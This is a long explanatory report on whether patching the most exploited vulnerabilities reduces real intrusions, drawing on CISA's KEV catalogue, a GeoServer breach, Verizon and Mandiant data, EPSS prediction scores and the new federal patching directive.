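# Does closing the most exploited attack routes reduce real compromise?

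## What is claimed and what would count as evidence

A computer intrusion happens when someone gains control of a system, or takes data from it, without the owner's permission. Security agencies hold that most intrusions begin in one of a few familiar ways, such as through a published but unfixed software flaw or a stolen password. Several governments therefore tell organisations to deal with the most common of these first. The United States keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have already used, and Australia publishes a short set of basic controls called the Essential Eight. This advice may well be right, but it is harder to establish whether following it reduces the number of successful intrusions, and the answer depends largely on what one counts.

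### An ordinary intrusion

CISA (2025), the US civilian cybersecurity agency, described a 2024 break-in at a large, unnamed federal agency. The affected agency ran GeoServer, a program for publishing map data, on servers open to the internet. On 30 June 2024 a critical vulnerability, or security flaw, in GeoServer became public. It let anyone, without logging in, send the server text that the program would run as code. The agency had not applied the patch, the corrected software that removes the flaw. It therefore had an exposure, which means that an attack route, or way into the system, was open whether or not anyone used it. A stolen password or a login page left facing the internet would also have been an attack route.

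According to CISA's reconstruction, the intruders found the flaw with an off-the-shelf scanning tool and used it on 11 July to enter the first GeoServer. This step, called initial access, turned the exposure into a compromise because an attacker now controlled one of the agency's machines. The intruders planted web shells (small scripts that accept commands through a web page) to let them return. They guessed passwords by brute force and moved on to a web server, then to a database server. On 24 July they used the same flaw to enter a second, still-unpatched GeoServer. The agency's monitoring software had flagged one of their tools on 15 July, but nobody noticed the alert. Staff discovered the break-in on 31 July, when the software flagged a suspicious file on the database server.

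CISA added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue on 15 July, four days after the first entry. Federal agencies must fix catalogued flaws by a deadline, which had not yet passed on 24 July. An agency that patched on the last permitted day would have met its obligation and still suffered both entries. Patching within ten days of disclosure would have closed this route in time. Much of the argument depends on what the intruders would have done next, which is unknown.

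### Four links in the claim

The claim that closing the most exploited routes reduces compromise is really a chain of four:

1. Attackers concentrate on a few routes out of the many that exist.
2. Organisations can close those routes, and can do so before attackers arrive.
3. An organisation that closes them suffers fewer compromises than it otherwise would have.
4. Compromise falls across all organisations taken together, once attackers have adjusted.

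It is easy to present evidence for one of these as though it settled the rest.

According to CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the 2021 directive that set up the KEV catalogue, attackers had ever used less than 4 per cent of published vulnerabilities. That is a strong reason to fix those flaws first, but it doesn't show that organisations can fix them in time. By the directive's figures, attackers were using 42 per cent of the exploited flaws on the day of disclosure, half within two days and three quarters within 28 days. The default deadline for recent flaws was two weeks. An organisation that took the full two weeks would therefore have fixed at least half of the exploited flaws after attacks had begun somewhere, though not necessarily against that organisation. The 4 per cent figure also doesn't measure what share of intrusions begin with a software flaw rather than, for example, a stolen password.

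Closing a route does not guarantee protection. If the agency had patched its first GeoServer on 12 July, its records would have shown a critical flaw fixed within two weeks of disclosure. The intruders would still have been inside, because a patch does not remove anyone who has already used the flaw to get in. A route closed promptly may also be one that nobody was going to use, or one of several that a patient intruder would have tried.

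The step from one organisation to all of them is the easiest to overlook. Suppose a criminal group has enough staff to break into 10 firms a month, out of 1,000 that are equally exposed. Half of the firms close the attack route, so the group spends its time on the other half. Compromises fall from 5 a month to 0 among the protected firms and rise from 5 to 10 among the rest, so the total stays at 10. Two researchers could both measure this correctly and still disagree about whether the control works, if one compares the two halves and the other counts all the victims.

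This is called displacement, where the attacker moves to another target, route or time. Displacement may be only partial. If the remaining victims are too few or too difficult to be worth the effort, the group may give up, which also benefits the unprotected firms. Comparing the two halves would then understate the control's effect. National totals alone can't settle the question either, because the number of attackers changes from year to year, so compromises could rise even if closing each route prevented some.

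### Exposures, compromises and harm

Reports on security programmes tend to treat fewer exposures, fewer compromises and less harm as the same thing. For example, CISA said the purpose of its 2021 directive was to protect federal systems and reduce cyber incidents, but the directive required agencies to fix the listed flaws and report on their progress. Such a programme produces plenty of data about exposures, but someone has to collect data about break-ins separately and then connect the two.

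Studies of security controls also measure different outcomes. In *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, Woods and Seymour (2024) gathered 18 studies, eleven of them from industry, that related security controls to what happened to real organisations facing real attackers. They excluded purely technical outcomes, such as whether an antivirus program recognised a given piece of malware. Even so, academic researchers tended to count infected devices or abuse coming from a network, while insurers counted claims. An infected laptop that the security team wipes within hours would count in a study of infected devices but usually not in a study of claims.

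Official surveys count a still wider range of events. *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), reports that 43 per cent of businesses had experienced a breach or attack in the previous twelve months. This includes phishing, even when staff merely received a fraudulent email, and 51 per cent of the affected businesses had experienced only phishing. Only 19 per cent of affected businesses, or roughly 8 per cent of all businesses, reported any negative outcome. The perceived cost of the most disruptive event was £0 at the median and £4,000 or more in the costliest 5 per cent of cases. About 1 per cent of businesses reported unauthorised access to files or networks by outsiders. A policy that halved that 1 per cent would be a considerable success but would barely change the 43 per cent figure.

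Harm can also change while compromise stays the same. If someone at the federal agency had read the alert of 15 July, the intrusion might have lasted four days instead of twenty, but it would still have been an intrusion. Backups similarly limit the damage from an attack without making a break-in less likely. These are good reasons to buy monitoring and backups, but they are not evidence that closing attack routes reduces compromise. The claim is about compromise, so evidence about exposures or losses bears on it only indirectly.

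### Why well-defended firms can report more incidents

The obvious test is to compare organisations that have a control with those that lack it. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, does this with unusually good data from a compulsory national survey of Israeli businesses, carried out in 2020 and 2021 with an 81 per cent response rate. It analyses the 993 firms that knew of a government security directive. Among firms that had all six of a set of basic controls, including two-factor login and up-to-date software, between 47 and 65 per cent had handled an incident in the past year, depending on whether they had fully implemented the directive. Among firms that lacked at least one of the six, the range was 38 to 41 per cent. A naive reading of these figures is that basic security attracts attackers.

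They are much better explained by selection effects, which are differences in outcome caused by which organisations adopt a control rather than by the control itself. One is timing, because firms buy security after a breach. Using Bank of Italy survey data, Biancotti found that a past attack gave firms a strong incentive to invest in defence. *The Cyber Risk Of Non-Financial Firms* (Columba, Cugliari and colleagues, 2026) found that firms also wrote more about cyber risk in company reports after an attack, so a researcher who uses such documents to measure security may be measuring the effect of the attack instead. It also found that defences take time to become effective, so a firm that has just added controls after an incident does not yet have much protection.

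Firms also differ in how much they attract criminals. Financial companies invest in the best controls but still suffer many attacks, which Woods and Seymour attribute to the attention they get from criminals. Size also matters, because a large organisation has more machines to attack. Woods and Seymour reviewed a study of web hosting companies in which the number of internet addresses and domains a company managed explained 71 per cent of the variation in abuse of its network, and dozens of security indicators explained only 3 percentage points more.

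Organisations also cannot report break-ins they never noticed. In the UK survey, 69 per cent of large businesses reported a breach or attack, compared with 42 per cent of the smallest, but DSIT cautions that smaller organisations may be worse at identifying and reporting them. In *Cyber attacks*, Biancotti (2017) found that 30.3 per cent of Italian firms reported some damage from a cyber attack in the year to September 2016, and put the figure at 45.2 per cent after correcting for firms that could not detect attacks or would not admit to them. If a new monitoring system reveals some of these missing cases, the buyer will record more attacks even though its security has improved.

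All of this makes controls look useless or harmful, as they do in some published studies. Security Magazine's *Greater Hospital IT Security Doesn't Mean Fewer Cyberattacks* (2018) reported one such study, of US hospitals, by Corey Angst and co-authors. *SoK*, Woods and Böhme's review of attempts to measure cyber risk, showed that simple correlations can even link installing updates to more compromise, and that indicators of security matter again once the analysis accounts for threat and for how much an organisation has open to attack. The result can also depend on when an organisation invests in security. In work on hospitals that Gandal and colleagues summarise, Kwon and Johnson separated investment made before a breach from investment made after one, and found that the early investors were less likely to be breached later.

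Selection can also make a control look more effective than it is. Organisations that use multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, paid the ransom in 69 per cent of ransomware cases, while those without it paid in 81 per cent. But MFA does not help to restore encrypted files. Woods and Seymour suggest, as one explanation, that MFA is a sign of more mature security in general, which also helps an organisation recover from ransomware. Crediting MFA with the lower payment rate would be a mistake, and anyone who finds fewer break-ins among firms with a particular control could make the same mistake.

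Gandal and colleagues tried to get round the problem with an instrumental variable, which is a factor that shifts how many controls a firm has but affects incidents in no other way. Theirs was whether the firm said that it had fully implemented the directive, which dated from June 2017, well before the incidents in the survey. The method amounts to a division:

effect of controls = (gap in incident rates between implementers and other firms) ÷ (gap in their use of controls)

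The estimated effect then reversed, and having all six basic controls lowered the estimated chance of an incident from 80 to 42 per cent for large, high-revenue firms that sold online and used cloud services.

The 38-point estimate assumes that the six controls account for the whole difference in incidents between firms that implemented the directive and those that didn't. That difference was about 6 points. The estimate divides it by 0.154 because, after adjustment for size, industry and similar factors, implementers were 15.4 points more likely to have all six controls. The assumption seems unlikely to hold. Implementers also had more of the other controls in the survey, and a firm that follows a 140-page directive probably takes other precautions that the survey didn't cover. The researchers raise a different concern, that some firms implemented the directive because of an incident, which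 they argue would make their estimate understate the effect. The p-value was 0.09, above the usual 0.05 threshold for a two-sided test. "Incident" also included attempts that security staff had to deal with, and only about a tenth of the firms that handled an incident reported harm. The study is good evidence that the raw correlation misleads, but weaker evidence of how much compromise the controls prevent.

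### Opportunistic and targeted attackers

How much closing a route helps depends on the attacker. An opportunistic attacker scans the internet for one flaw and breaks in wherever it turns up, so a patched server is usually safe from that attempt. A targeted attacker wants a particular victim and will respond to a patched server by looking for a password, a supplier or another flaw. Closing one route delays this attacker, or perhaps just makes the attack harder.

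It can be difficult to tell opportunistic attackers from persistent ones from the outside. The GeoServer intruders began with a scan and relied largely on publicly available tools, which fits an opportunist. They then spent nearly three weeks moving through one organisation and entered it a second time through the same flaw, which looks more like persistence. A study that mixes both kinds of attacker produces an average that will not apply to a population with a different mix. Woods and Seymour therefore argue that a control's effectiveness is only meaningful relative to a given threat.

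The same difficulty is greater with an AI attacker far more capable than today's. It might find flaws that nobody has listed, and might need so little effort per victim that it could pursue all of them as persistently as human attackers pursue a few. Almost all the evidence on closing routes comes from attackers who had to ration their skill and time, and how much of it would apply to attackers without those limits is an open question.

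## Which routes attackers use: incident counts and exploitation data

Advising organisations to close the most exploited routes first makes sense only if attackers concentrate on a few. Incident counts, which sort real break-ins by how they began, and network sensors, which record which software flaws people try to exploit, both show strong concentration. However, the figures depend heavily on whose cases are included and what counts as exploitation.

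### Verizon's count of breaches

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* combines anonymised case records from almost a hundred contributors, including incident response firms, police forces and insurance brokers, with Verizon's own investigations and publicly disclosed cases. It describes them all in one vocabulary. An incident is any event that harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. A breach is an incident in which an unauthorised party definitely obtained data. This edition of the annual report covers more than 31,000 incidents, including more than 22,000 breaches, from 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2025.

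Verizon's analysis of how attackers get in covers about 20,000 breaches, excluding those that came from an employee's mistake or misuse of access. Of these, 31 per cent began with attackers exploiting a software flaw, up from 20 per cent a year earlier. Credential abuse, such as logging in with a stolen password, fell from 22 to 13 per cent. Phishing stayed at 16 per cent. Pretexting, in which the attacker uses an invented story to persuade someone to help, often by phone, made up 6 per cent.

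Those four routes cover at most two thirds of the breaches. Verizon's rule is to leave unknown values out of its samples, but it can have left out few breaches here. Subtracting errors and misuse (about 11 per cent) from the total gives almost exactly the number it used. The other third therefore probably includes many cases in which someone clearly hacked in but nobody could establish how. Elsewhere in its figures, Verizon uses "Other" for hacking it could not classify.

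Relabelling accounts for 3 points of the 9-point fall in credential abuse. Verizon began tracking pretexting as a separate entry route this year, and some breaches involve both pretexting and credential abuse. Under the old categories, credential abuse would have stood at 16 per cent. The sample also changed, as Verizon took on more contributors and collected more cases in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns. When a gang uses one flaw to rob hundreds of firms, each firm adds a breach to the exploitation total, so some of the rise in exploitation from 20 to 31 per cent may reflect which cases Verizon gathered. Verizon puts its random sampling error for breaches at no more than 0.9 percentage points, but that margin doesn't account for a change in who supplies the cases.

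A route's share of breaches can also fall while the number of breaches through it rises. Thirteen per cent of 20,000 breaches is 2,600. If the previous year's sample had held 10,000, its 22 per cent would have been 2,200.

### Why Mandiant's figures differ

*M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers only the targeted attacks that Mandiant, Google's incident response business, investigated in 2025. Exploits were the way in for 32 per cent of the cases where Mandiant could identify one.

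| First way in | Verizon, 2026 edition (previous edition) | Mandiant, 2025 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited software flaw | 31% (20%) | 32% |
| Stolen or abused credentials | 13% (22%) | 9% (16%) |
| Phishing | 16% (16%) | 6%, email only (14%) |
| Pretexting or voice phishing | 6% | 11% |
| Access gained earlier by another group | no separate figure | 10% (8%) |

The near-agreement in the first row is partly luck, since the two companies count different things. Ransomware was present in 48 per cent of the breaches Verizon counted but 13 per cent of Mandiant's investigations. Mandiant found evidence of data theft in 40 per cent of its cases, so many of the others might not qualify as breaches under Verizon's definition.

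The categories also divide the same events differently. Mandiant uses "prior compromise" for cases where one group broke in and another took over its foothold. The first group may have entered through a malicious advertisement or a phishing email, but Mandiant doesn't count the case under that route. Similarly, "stolen credentials" typically covers cases where the earliest trace of the attacker is a login with a valid password, though an unnoticed phishing message may have supplied that password months before.

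Exploitation leads in two very different samples, with roughly a third of cases, which makes the finding more believable. The order below first place is much less informative. Exploitation's lead also varies by industry. In Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), exploitation began 38 per cent of breaches in manufacturing and 20 per cent in healthcare. In finance it was barely ahead of phishing, at 22 per cent against 20. A bank that based its priorities on the global ranking would overestimate the gap between its first and second problems.

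### How few flaws attackers use

An organisation can't close "exploitation of a software flaw" as a single route. The public register of flaws, known as the CVE list, has more than 318,000 entries, and an attacker may need only one of those flaws. The case for prioritising therefore also depends on attacks being concentrated on a small share of them.

Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, found that sensors recorded attempts to exploit 12,243 of 192,035 published flaws (6.4 per cent) between July 2016 and December 2022. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had found 5 per cent. Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* later reported a share of about 6 per cent of 237,687 flaws. The newest count, in Empirical Security's *Empirical Foundation*, is more than 18,000 exploited flaws, or just under 6 per cent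 of the current register. Empirical Security is a security company that helps to develop the main prediction model.

The share of registered flaws with recorded exploitation is small and has hardly changed, but the workload can still increase because the register has grown by about two thirds since the end of 2022. The number of such flaws has therefore risen by nearly half, although some of that increase comes from better sensors.

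Jacobs and colleagues counted a flaw as exploited if sensors recorded any attempt to use it, whether or not the attempt succeeded or the target even had the flaw. The sensors are intrusion detection systems and honeypots, which are decoy machines set up to be attacked. Some attempts come from researchers scanning the internet, though the team believed these were a small part. The counts can also miss exploitation, because most of the sensors recognise only attacks for which someone has written a signature, and they cover internet-facing systems far better than, say, medical devices. Empirical Security concedes that its own total is too low, because a flaw without observed activity may have been exploited without anyone noticing. The 6 per cent is therefore the share of flaws with detected exploitation attempts, and the share behind actual compromises could be considerably smaller.

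Exploitation is very uneven within that 6 per cent. According to Cyentia Institute, half of the exploited flaws were never tried against more than 1 in 5,000 organisations, and fewer than 5 per cent were tried against more than a tenth. That works out to roughly 700 widely tried flaws out of nearly 238,000. This is the best evidence for concentration in the literature on flaws, and it suggests that fixing a short list could matter a great deal if someone could pick the right 700.

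### Predicting which flaws come next

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is meant to predict which flaws attackers will try to exploit. A working group at FIRST, an international forum of incident response teams, has run it since 2020. EPSS gives every published flaw a probability, updated daily, that sensors will record an attempt to exploit it in the next 30 days. The first version covered the next year, which practitioners found of little use for deciding what to fix that month.

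Jacobs and colleagues built the third version from a daily record of whether any of four sensor networks had detected an attempt to exploit each flaw. They matched this with 1,477 facts about the flaw, including its vendor, its age, words in its description and whether anyone had published code that exploits it. They then used gradient boosting, a machine-learning method that builds a series of decision trees, each reducing the errors left by those before it. They trained the final model on data from the year to 31 October 2022, used it to score every flaw as of 1 December, and compared those scores with what the sensors recorded over the following 30 days. Testing on a later month is important because a model can reproduce the attacks in its training data without being able to predict new ones.

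They judged the model, and any other rule for choosing what to patch, by two fractions:

coverage = exploited flaws that the rule selects ÷ all exploited flaws

efficiency = exploited flaws that the rule selects ÷ all flaws that the rule selects

Patching at a lower EPSS score raises coverage and generally lowers efficiency. The area under a curve that plots one against the other measures this trade-off, and a perfect model would score 1. The third version of EPSS scored 0.78, compared with 0.05 for the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the industry's standard rating of a flaw's severity.

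A fifth version of EPSS came out in June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that it scored 0.633 on data from May 2026, compared with 0.514 for the fourth version and about 0.025 for random guessing. The model's own developers produced these figures. Outsiders can't fully rerun the work because, as *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out, FIRST publishes the model's scores and general method but not the underlying data or code.

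### A month of patching, by severity and by exploitation

Suppose that on 1 December 2022 someone had to choose which of the 192,000 published flaws to fix. Over the next 30 days, sensors would record attempts to exploit almost 8,000 of them. The person could fix every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more out of 10 (those rated "high" or "critical"), only the flaws in CISA's KEV catalogue, or every flaw that EPSS rates above a chosen probability. The counts below are approximate and calculated from the percentages that Jacobs and colleagues reported.

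| Rule | Flaws to fix | Attacked that month | Not attacked that month | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7 or more | 110,000 | 6,500 | 103,500 | 82% |
| EPSS score of 0.088 or more | 14,000 | 6,500 | 7,500 | 82% |
| In the KEV catalogue | 900 | 480 | 420 | 6% |

Patching by severity would have spent about 94 per cent of the effort on flaws that nobody was seen attacking that month. Patching by EPSS would have reached the same coverage with an eighth of the work. Patching from the KEV catalogue, which lists flaws known to have been exploited, would have wasted the least effort of the three but missed 94 per cent of the flaws under attack. Patching only the flaws for which Metasploit, a common toolkit for testing defences, had a ready-made exploit would have done better than the catalogue on both measures, with 15 per cent coverage and 60 per cent efficiency.

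The catalogue's 6 per cent coverage may understate its share of attacks, because coverage counts each exploited flaw once, whether attackers try it on a tenth of the world's organisations or on 1 in 5,000. If the catalogue contains mostly widespread flaws, it could account for far more than 6 per cent of attacks. Jacobs and colleagues left the volume and spread of exploitation to future work, so their comparison can't show whether it does. Some of the effort counted as "wasted" may also have been useful, since a flaw that was quiet in December might have come under attack in January, when organisations that had already fixed it would have been protected.

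No organisation runs all the software on the register, so the saving for any one of them depends on what it has installed. A more serious limitation is that coverage does not measure compromise. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* makes a similar comparison with newer data, in which EPSS cuts the share of flaws to fix from 50.7 to 6 per cent, and calls this a big saving "for roughly the same security outcome". The outcome here is the proportion of attacked flaws that appear on the to-do list, and the comparison involved no patching or counting of break-ins. The EPSS results are good evidence that severity is a poor guide to which flaws attackers exploit and that better guides exist, but they don't show how many intrusions an organisation avoids by following one.

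### Break-ins that the counts miss

A breach enters Verizon's data only if the attack succeeded, somebody noticed it and the record reached a contributor. For this reason, Tony Martin-Vegue, a risk specialist who wrote an appendix to the Verizon report, warns readers not to treat its percentages as an organisation's chance of suffering a given attack.

This filter probably undercounts some routes more than others. Extortionists announce themselves, and in 14 per cent of Mandiant's 2025 cases the victim learned of the intrusion from the attacker, usually in a ransom note. Spies try to stay hidden, and the median espionage intrusion in the same data went undetected for 122 days. Intrusions that nobody has detected are in no dataset, so a route that spies prefer will look rarer than it is.

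Cases with no known entry point can distort the ranking even more. Mandiant's 32 per cent is a share of the investigations where it could identify the entry point. If it could do so in 60 of every 100 investigations (an invented figure), exploits would account for 19 of those 60 and anywhere from none to all of the other 40. Their true share of the hundred could then be between 19 and 59 per cent. There's little reason to expect the unexplained cases to resemble the explained ones, because investigators are more likely to miss the entry point when an intruder has been inside for months or has logged in as an employee.

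### Used is not the same as needed

Even a perfect record of entry points would not show how many breaches each fix prevents. Verizon classifies each breach by the first step it can determine. Credential abuse is that first step in 13 per cent of breaches, but it appears somewhere in 39 per cent. For example, if an intruder exploits a flaw in a web server and then uses a stolen administrator password to reach the customer database, the breach counts as exploitation. A patch might have stopped it, but so might a second login factor on the administrator's account, which a ranking by entry point would not reflect.

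The same ranking can lead readers to overestimate the benefit of patching, since an intruder who found the server patched might have used a stolen password instead. The 31 per cent is therefore not the share of breaches that patching would have prevented.

Some of those breaches also happened before a patch existed. The three flaws that Mandiant saw exploited most often in 2025 were in SAP NetWeaver, Oracle E-Business Suite and Microsoft SharePoint, programs that large organisations use to run their business or share documents. All three were zero-days, flaws that attackers use before the vendor has a fix. The first victims could have protected themselves only in other ways, such as keeping the server off the open internet. Later victims had a chance to patch. At least four groups probably used the SAP flaw before the patch came out in April 2025, and Mandiant's parent company tracked six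 more that began afterwards. The headline share for exploitation includes both groups of victims, but faster patching could have helped only the later ones.

### A ranking that moves

Verizon's previous edition put stolen credentials at 22 per cent and exploitation at 20, so a defender who set priorities from it would have put credentials first. A year later, exploitation was more than twice as common as credential abuse. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that this was the first time in 19 editions that credential theft was not the top route. The data predates the surge in AI-assisted searching for flaws, according to the same article, so the ranking may have changed again since October 2025.

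The new category and the wider sample make the change at the top look more sudden than it was. Exploits have been the most common route in Mandiant's investigations for six years in a row. The ranking below them has changed more, with email phishing falling from 22 per cent of cases in 2022 to 6 per cent in 2025 and voice phishing rising to second place. Broad categories like these seem to change over a few years, which gives an organisation some time to adjust. Old priorities still have some value in the meantime, as the 39 per cent for credential abuse shows.

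The individual flaws that attackers exploit change much faster. None of Mandiant's top three was publicly known when 2025 began, so no list that existed in January could have included them. Attackers also become less likely to return to a flaw the longer it goes unexploited. Verizon estimated the chance that they would return within 30 days, using 1.4 million daily observations of about 1,000 flaws from the KEV catalogue over six years. That chance fell by about half after a month without exploitation, halved again by three months and again by about nine. After a year, a catalogued flaw was about as likely to be exploited as one that nobody had ever exploited.

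Attackers keep targeting other flaws for years. Sensors detected activity against 991 of the catalogue's 1,526 entries over a recent twelve-month period. Nearly half of those were attacked almost every day, and four fifths of that persistent group dated from before 2024. The Cyentia Institute found that 38 per cent of exploitation attempts targeted flaws more than ten years old. An organisation that still has one of these flaws should fix it. But one that patched them years ago gains nothing further, however often attackers try to exploit them, and its remaining exposure to software flaws lies mostly in future ones.

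## Lists of exploited vulnerabilities: the record of the KEV catalogue

A list of the flaws that attackers use can help only if organisations act on it before attackers reach them. CISA's KEV catalogue is a good test of this because its deadlines bind one large group of organisations, the US civilian federal agencies, but no one else. Nearly five years of deadlines have produced plenty of data about patching, but it is much harder to find out whether they have prevented break-ins.

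### How a flaw gets onto the list

CISA adds a flaw to the KEV catalogue only if it has an entry in the CVE register, there is reliable evidence that someone has used it in a real attack, even a failed one, and there is a clear remedy, such as an update from the vendor. Scanning for the flaw or publishing code that demonstrates it does not count as evidence.

Most of the evidence of exploitation comes from security companies, researchers and partner governments. CISA's analysts also search public reports every day and buy threat intelligence, some of it from honeypots. CISA says it lists a flaw within 24 hours of learning that it has been exploited, but it leaves the flaw off if it doubts the report. It removes an entry only when the vendor's update does more harm than the flaw would, and it restores the entry once the vendor has fixed the update. The catalogue therefore keeps growing. It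 gained about 17 new entries a month in 2023, according to *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024).

These conditions keep some exploited flaws out of the catalogue. A zero-day with no patch and no other remedy can't qualify, however many victims it has. Edwards, of Bitsight, which rates organisations' security by scanning the internet, suspects that CISA also leaves out flaws that are rare or unlikely to affect federal agencies, such as those in the game Minecraft. That would help explain why the catalogue held only 6 per cent of the flaws under attack in the comparison by Jacobs and colleagues.

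### What the 2021 directive required

BOD 22-01 was a binding operational directive, an order that civilian agencies must follow by law. It gave them 60 days to revise their procedures. They then had six months to fix any listed flaw with a CVE number from before 2021 and two weeks to fix a newer one, although CISA could change these deadlines. According to Edwards, three weeks became the usual deadline in early 2022. CISA granted no waivers, so an agency that couldn't patch a machine in time had to take it off the network.

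Agencies also had to report their progress, automatically through a central dashboard or, from October 2022, by hand every two weeks. However, the directive did not penalise agencies that missed a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

### Four questions that set the new deadlines

On 10 June 2026 CISA (2026) issued a replacement, BOD 26-04, partly because artificial intelligence may shorten the time between a patch and the first attack. The old directive had asked mainly whether a flaw was on the list. The new one sets a deadline for each flaw on each machine by asking four questions:

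1. **Asset exposure:** can untrusted outsiders reach the machine over a public network such as the internet?
2. **KEV status:** is the flaw in the catalogue?
3. **Exploit automation:** can attackers reliably automate every step up to and including exploitation, from finding targets to delivering the attack?
4. **Technical impact:** does the attacker gain total control of the vulnerable software, or only partial control?

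The agency answers the first question, and CISA publishes answers to the others. Red Sky Alliance's *Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reproduces the directive's definitions. Any flaw that reliably reveals login credentials counts as giving total control, while a flaw that only lets an attacker crash the software counts as giving partial control.

The answers can combine in sixteen ways. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists the deadline for each:

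| Exposed to the internet | Automatable | Control gained | Deadline if in the KEV catalogue | Deadline if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days and forensic triage | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 3 days and forensic triage | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 3 days and forensic triage | 60 days |
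| No | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | No | Total | 14 days | Next system upgrade |
| No | No | Partial | 14 days | Next system upgrade |

Agencies have three days to patch a flaw if at least three of the four answers are bad, and never more than fourteen days to patch a listed flaw. "Forensic triage" means the agency must also check whether someone has already broken into the machine. Under the old rules, an agency could patch on time and still miss an intruder who was already inside.

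AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies* reports CISA's finding that about 1 per cent of agencies' vulnerabilities needed fixing within three days, and that more than 60 per cent could wait for the next system update. According to FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, agencies must follow the directive's new deadlines from 7 December 2026. There are therefore no results to judge yet.

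### The GeoServer flaw under the new rules

The GeoServer case shows what difference the change could make. The flaw became public on 30 June 2024. Attackers first broke in on 11 July, CISA listed the flaw on 15 July, and attackers broke in again on 24 July. Under the usual three-week deadline at the time, the breached agency would have had until early August to fix it.

If BOD 26-04 had been in force and the agency had found the flaw on its servers on 1 July, it would have had to patch by 4 July, a week before the intruders arrived. The flaw was not yet in the catalogue, but the directive still sets a three-day deadline when a flaw is exposed to the internet, gives an attacker total control and can be exploited automatically. The agency's servers faced the internet. The flaw let anyone run code on them without logging in, which would almost certainly count as total control. Attacks could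 probably be automated, since an attacker could scan for vulnerable servers and send each one the same malicious request.

The result depends heavily on the automation rating. If CISA had judged the flaw hard to automate, the deadline would have been fourteen days away, on 15 July, and the first break-in would have come before it. Garrity's *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines* gives an example of a flaw under active exploitation that CISA rated as giving an attacker total control but not as automatable. Garrity's company, VulnCheck, which sells such ratings, says that CISA has rated only 45.8 per cent of published flaws. Agencies would have to judge the rest themselves. FedRAMP tells cloud providers to assume that a flaw is automatable unless they have evidence that it isn't, which seems the safer default.

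The deadline also depends on how soon the agency looks for the flaw, so an agency that scans slowly gets a later one. Under the directive, the time allowed starts when CISA lists the flaw or when the agency identifies it on a machine and updates the dashboard, whichever comes first. If the agency had not found the flaw by 15 July, its three days would have started only then, four days after the intruders entered the network.

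Once CISA had listed the flaw, the agency would have had to patch it and complete forensic triage by 18 July, six days before the second break-in, whatever the automation rating. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, CISA's guidance recommends that staff preserve evidence that would vanish when a machine shuts down, and only then patch. Between 24 and 48 hours after the listing, they should look for unauthorised access, movement to other machines and tools that would let an intruder return. Competent checks would have had a fair chance of finding the web shells on the first server nearly two weeks before staff discovered the break-in.

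The directive also lets agencies gain time by disconnecting a machine from the internet. Before the listing, this would have extended the GeoServer deadline from three days to sixty. After the listing, disconnecting the machine would not have extended the deadline if CISA had rated the flaw automatable, because a listed flaw that is automatable and gives total control has a three-day deadline even on an internal machine.

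All of this assumes that the agency would have met the deadline. A CISA official told reporters that agencies would be able to, but their record under the old rules was mixed.

### Do organisations fix listed flaws faster?

CISA says organisations fix flaws in the catalogue 3.5 times faster than other flaws. It gives no source, but the figure matches Edwards's and probably comes from the same data, in which case it is not independent evidence.

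Edwards used Bitsight's scans of more than a million organisations. For each flaw that a scan detected, Bitsight recorded when it first and last saw the flaw and whether the organisation had fixed it by then. Many flaws were still open at the last scan. Leaving those out would make organisations look quicker than they are, so Edwards used the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate survival when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. It multiplies together the fractions left open in successive periods:

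share still open = (1 − fixed in period 1 ÷ open at start of period 1) × (1 − fixed in period 2 ÷ open at start of period 2) × …

Suppose scans detect 100 flaws and organisations fix 20 in the first month. Bitsight then loses sight of ten others, which leaves 70 under observation, and organisations fix 14 of those in the second month. Because 80 per cent of the observed flaws stayed open each month, the estimated share still open after two months is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent. The ten lost flaws count only in the first month's figure.

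By this method, organisations took 174 days to fix half of the listed flaws and 621 days to fix half of the others. But nearly 60 per cent of the listed flaws in the sample were rated "critical", the highest severity, compared with about 30 per cent of the rest, and organisations tend to fix critical flaws sooner whether or not CISA lists them. When Edwards compared flaws of the same severity, organisations fixed listed flaws 2.6 times faster than unlisted ones if they were critical, 1.8 times faster if they were rated "high", and hardly faster if they were rated "medium". The overall ratio is larger than the ratio at any single level because more of the listed flaws were critical.

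Even the figure of 2.6 does not measure the effect of the catalogue alone, because a flaw that attackers are using also gets press coverage, warnings from the vendor and urgent calls from security suppliers, and many organisations would hurry to fix it without the catalogue. In Edwards's figures, organisations fixed listed flaws with a known link to ransomware about 2.5 times faster than other listed flaws, which also suggests that factors besides listing affect how fast they patch. To isolate the effect of listing, a study would have to show that patching of a flaw speeds up when CISA lists it, beyond any increase that news of the exploitation had already caused.

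### Federal agencies compared with everyone else

A better comparison is between federal agencies and other organisations, because the deadlines bind only the agencies. Edwards found that agencies fixed 63 per cent more listed flaws by the deadline in relative terms, with an average absolute gap of about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies fixed 53.6 per cent in time and the others 34.2 per cent. That gain is worthwhile, but agencies still missed nearly half the deadlines in one of the most urgent groups, so it is hard to share CISA's confidence about a three-day deadline.

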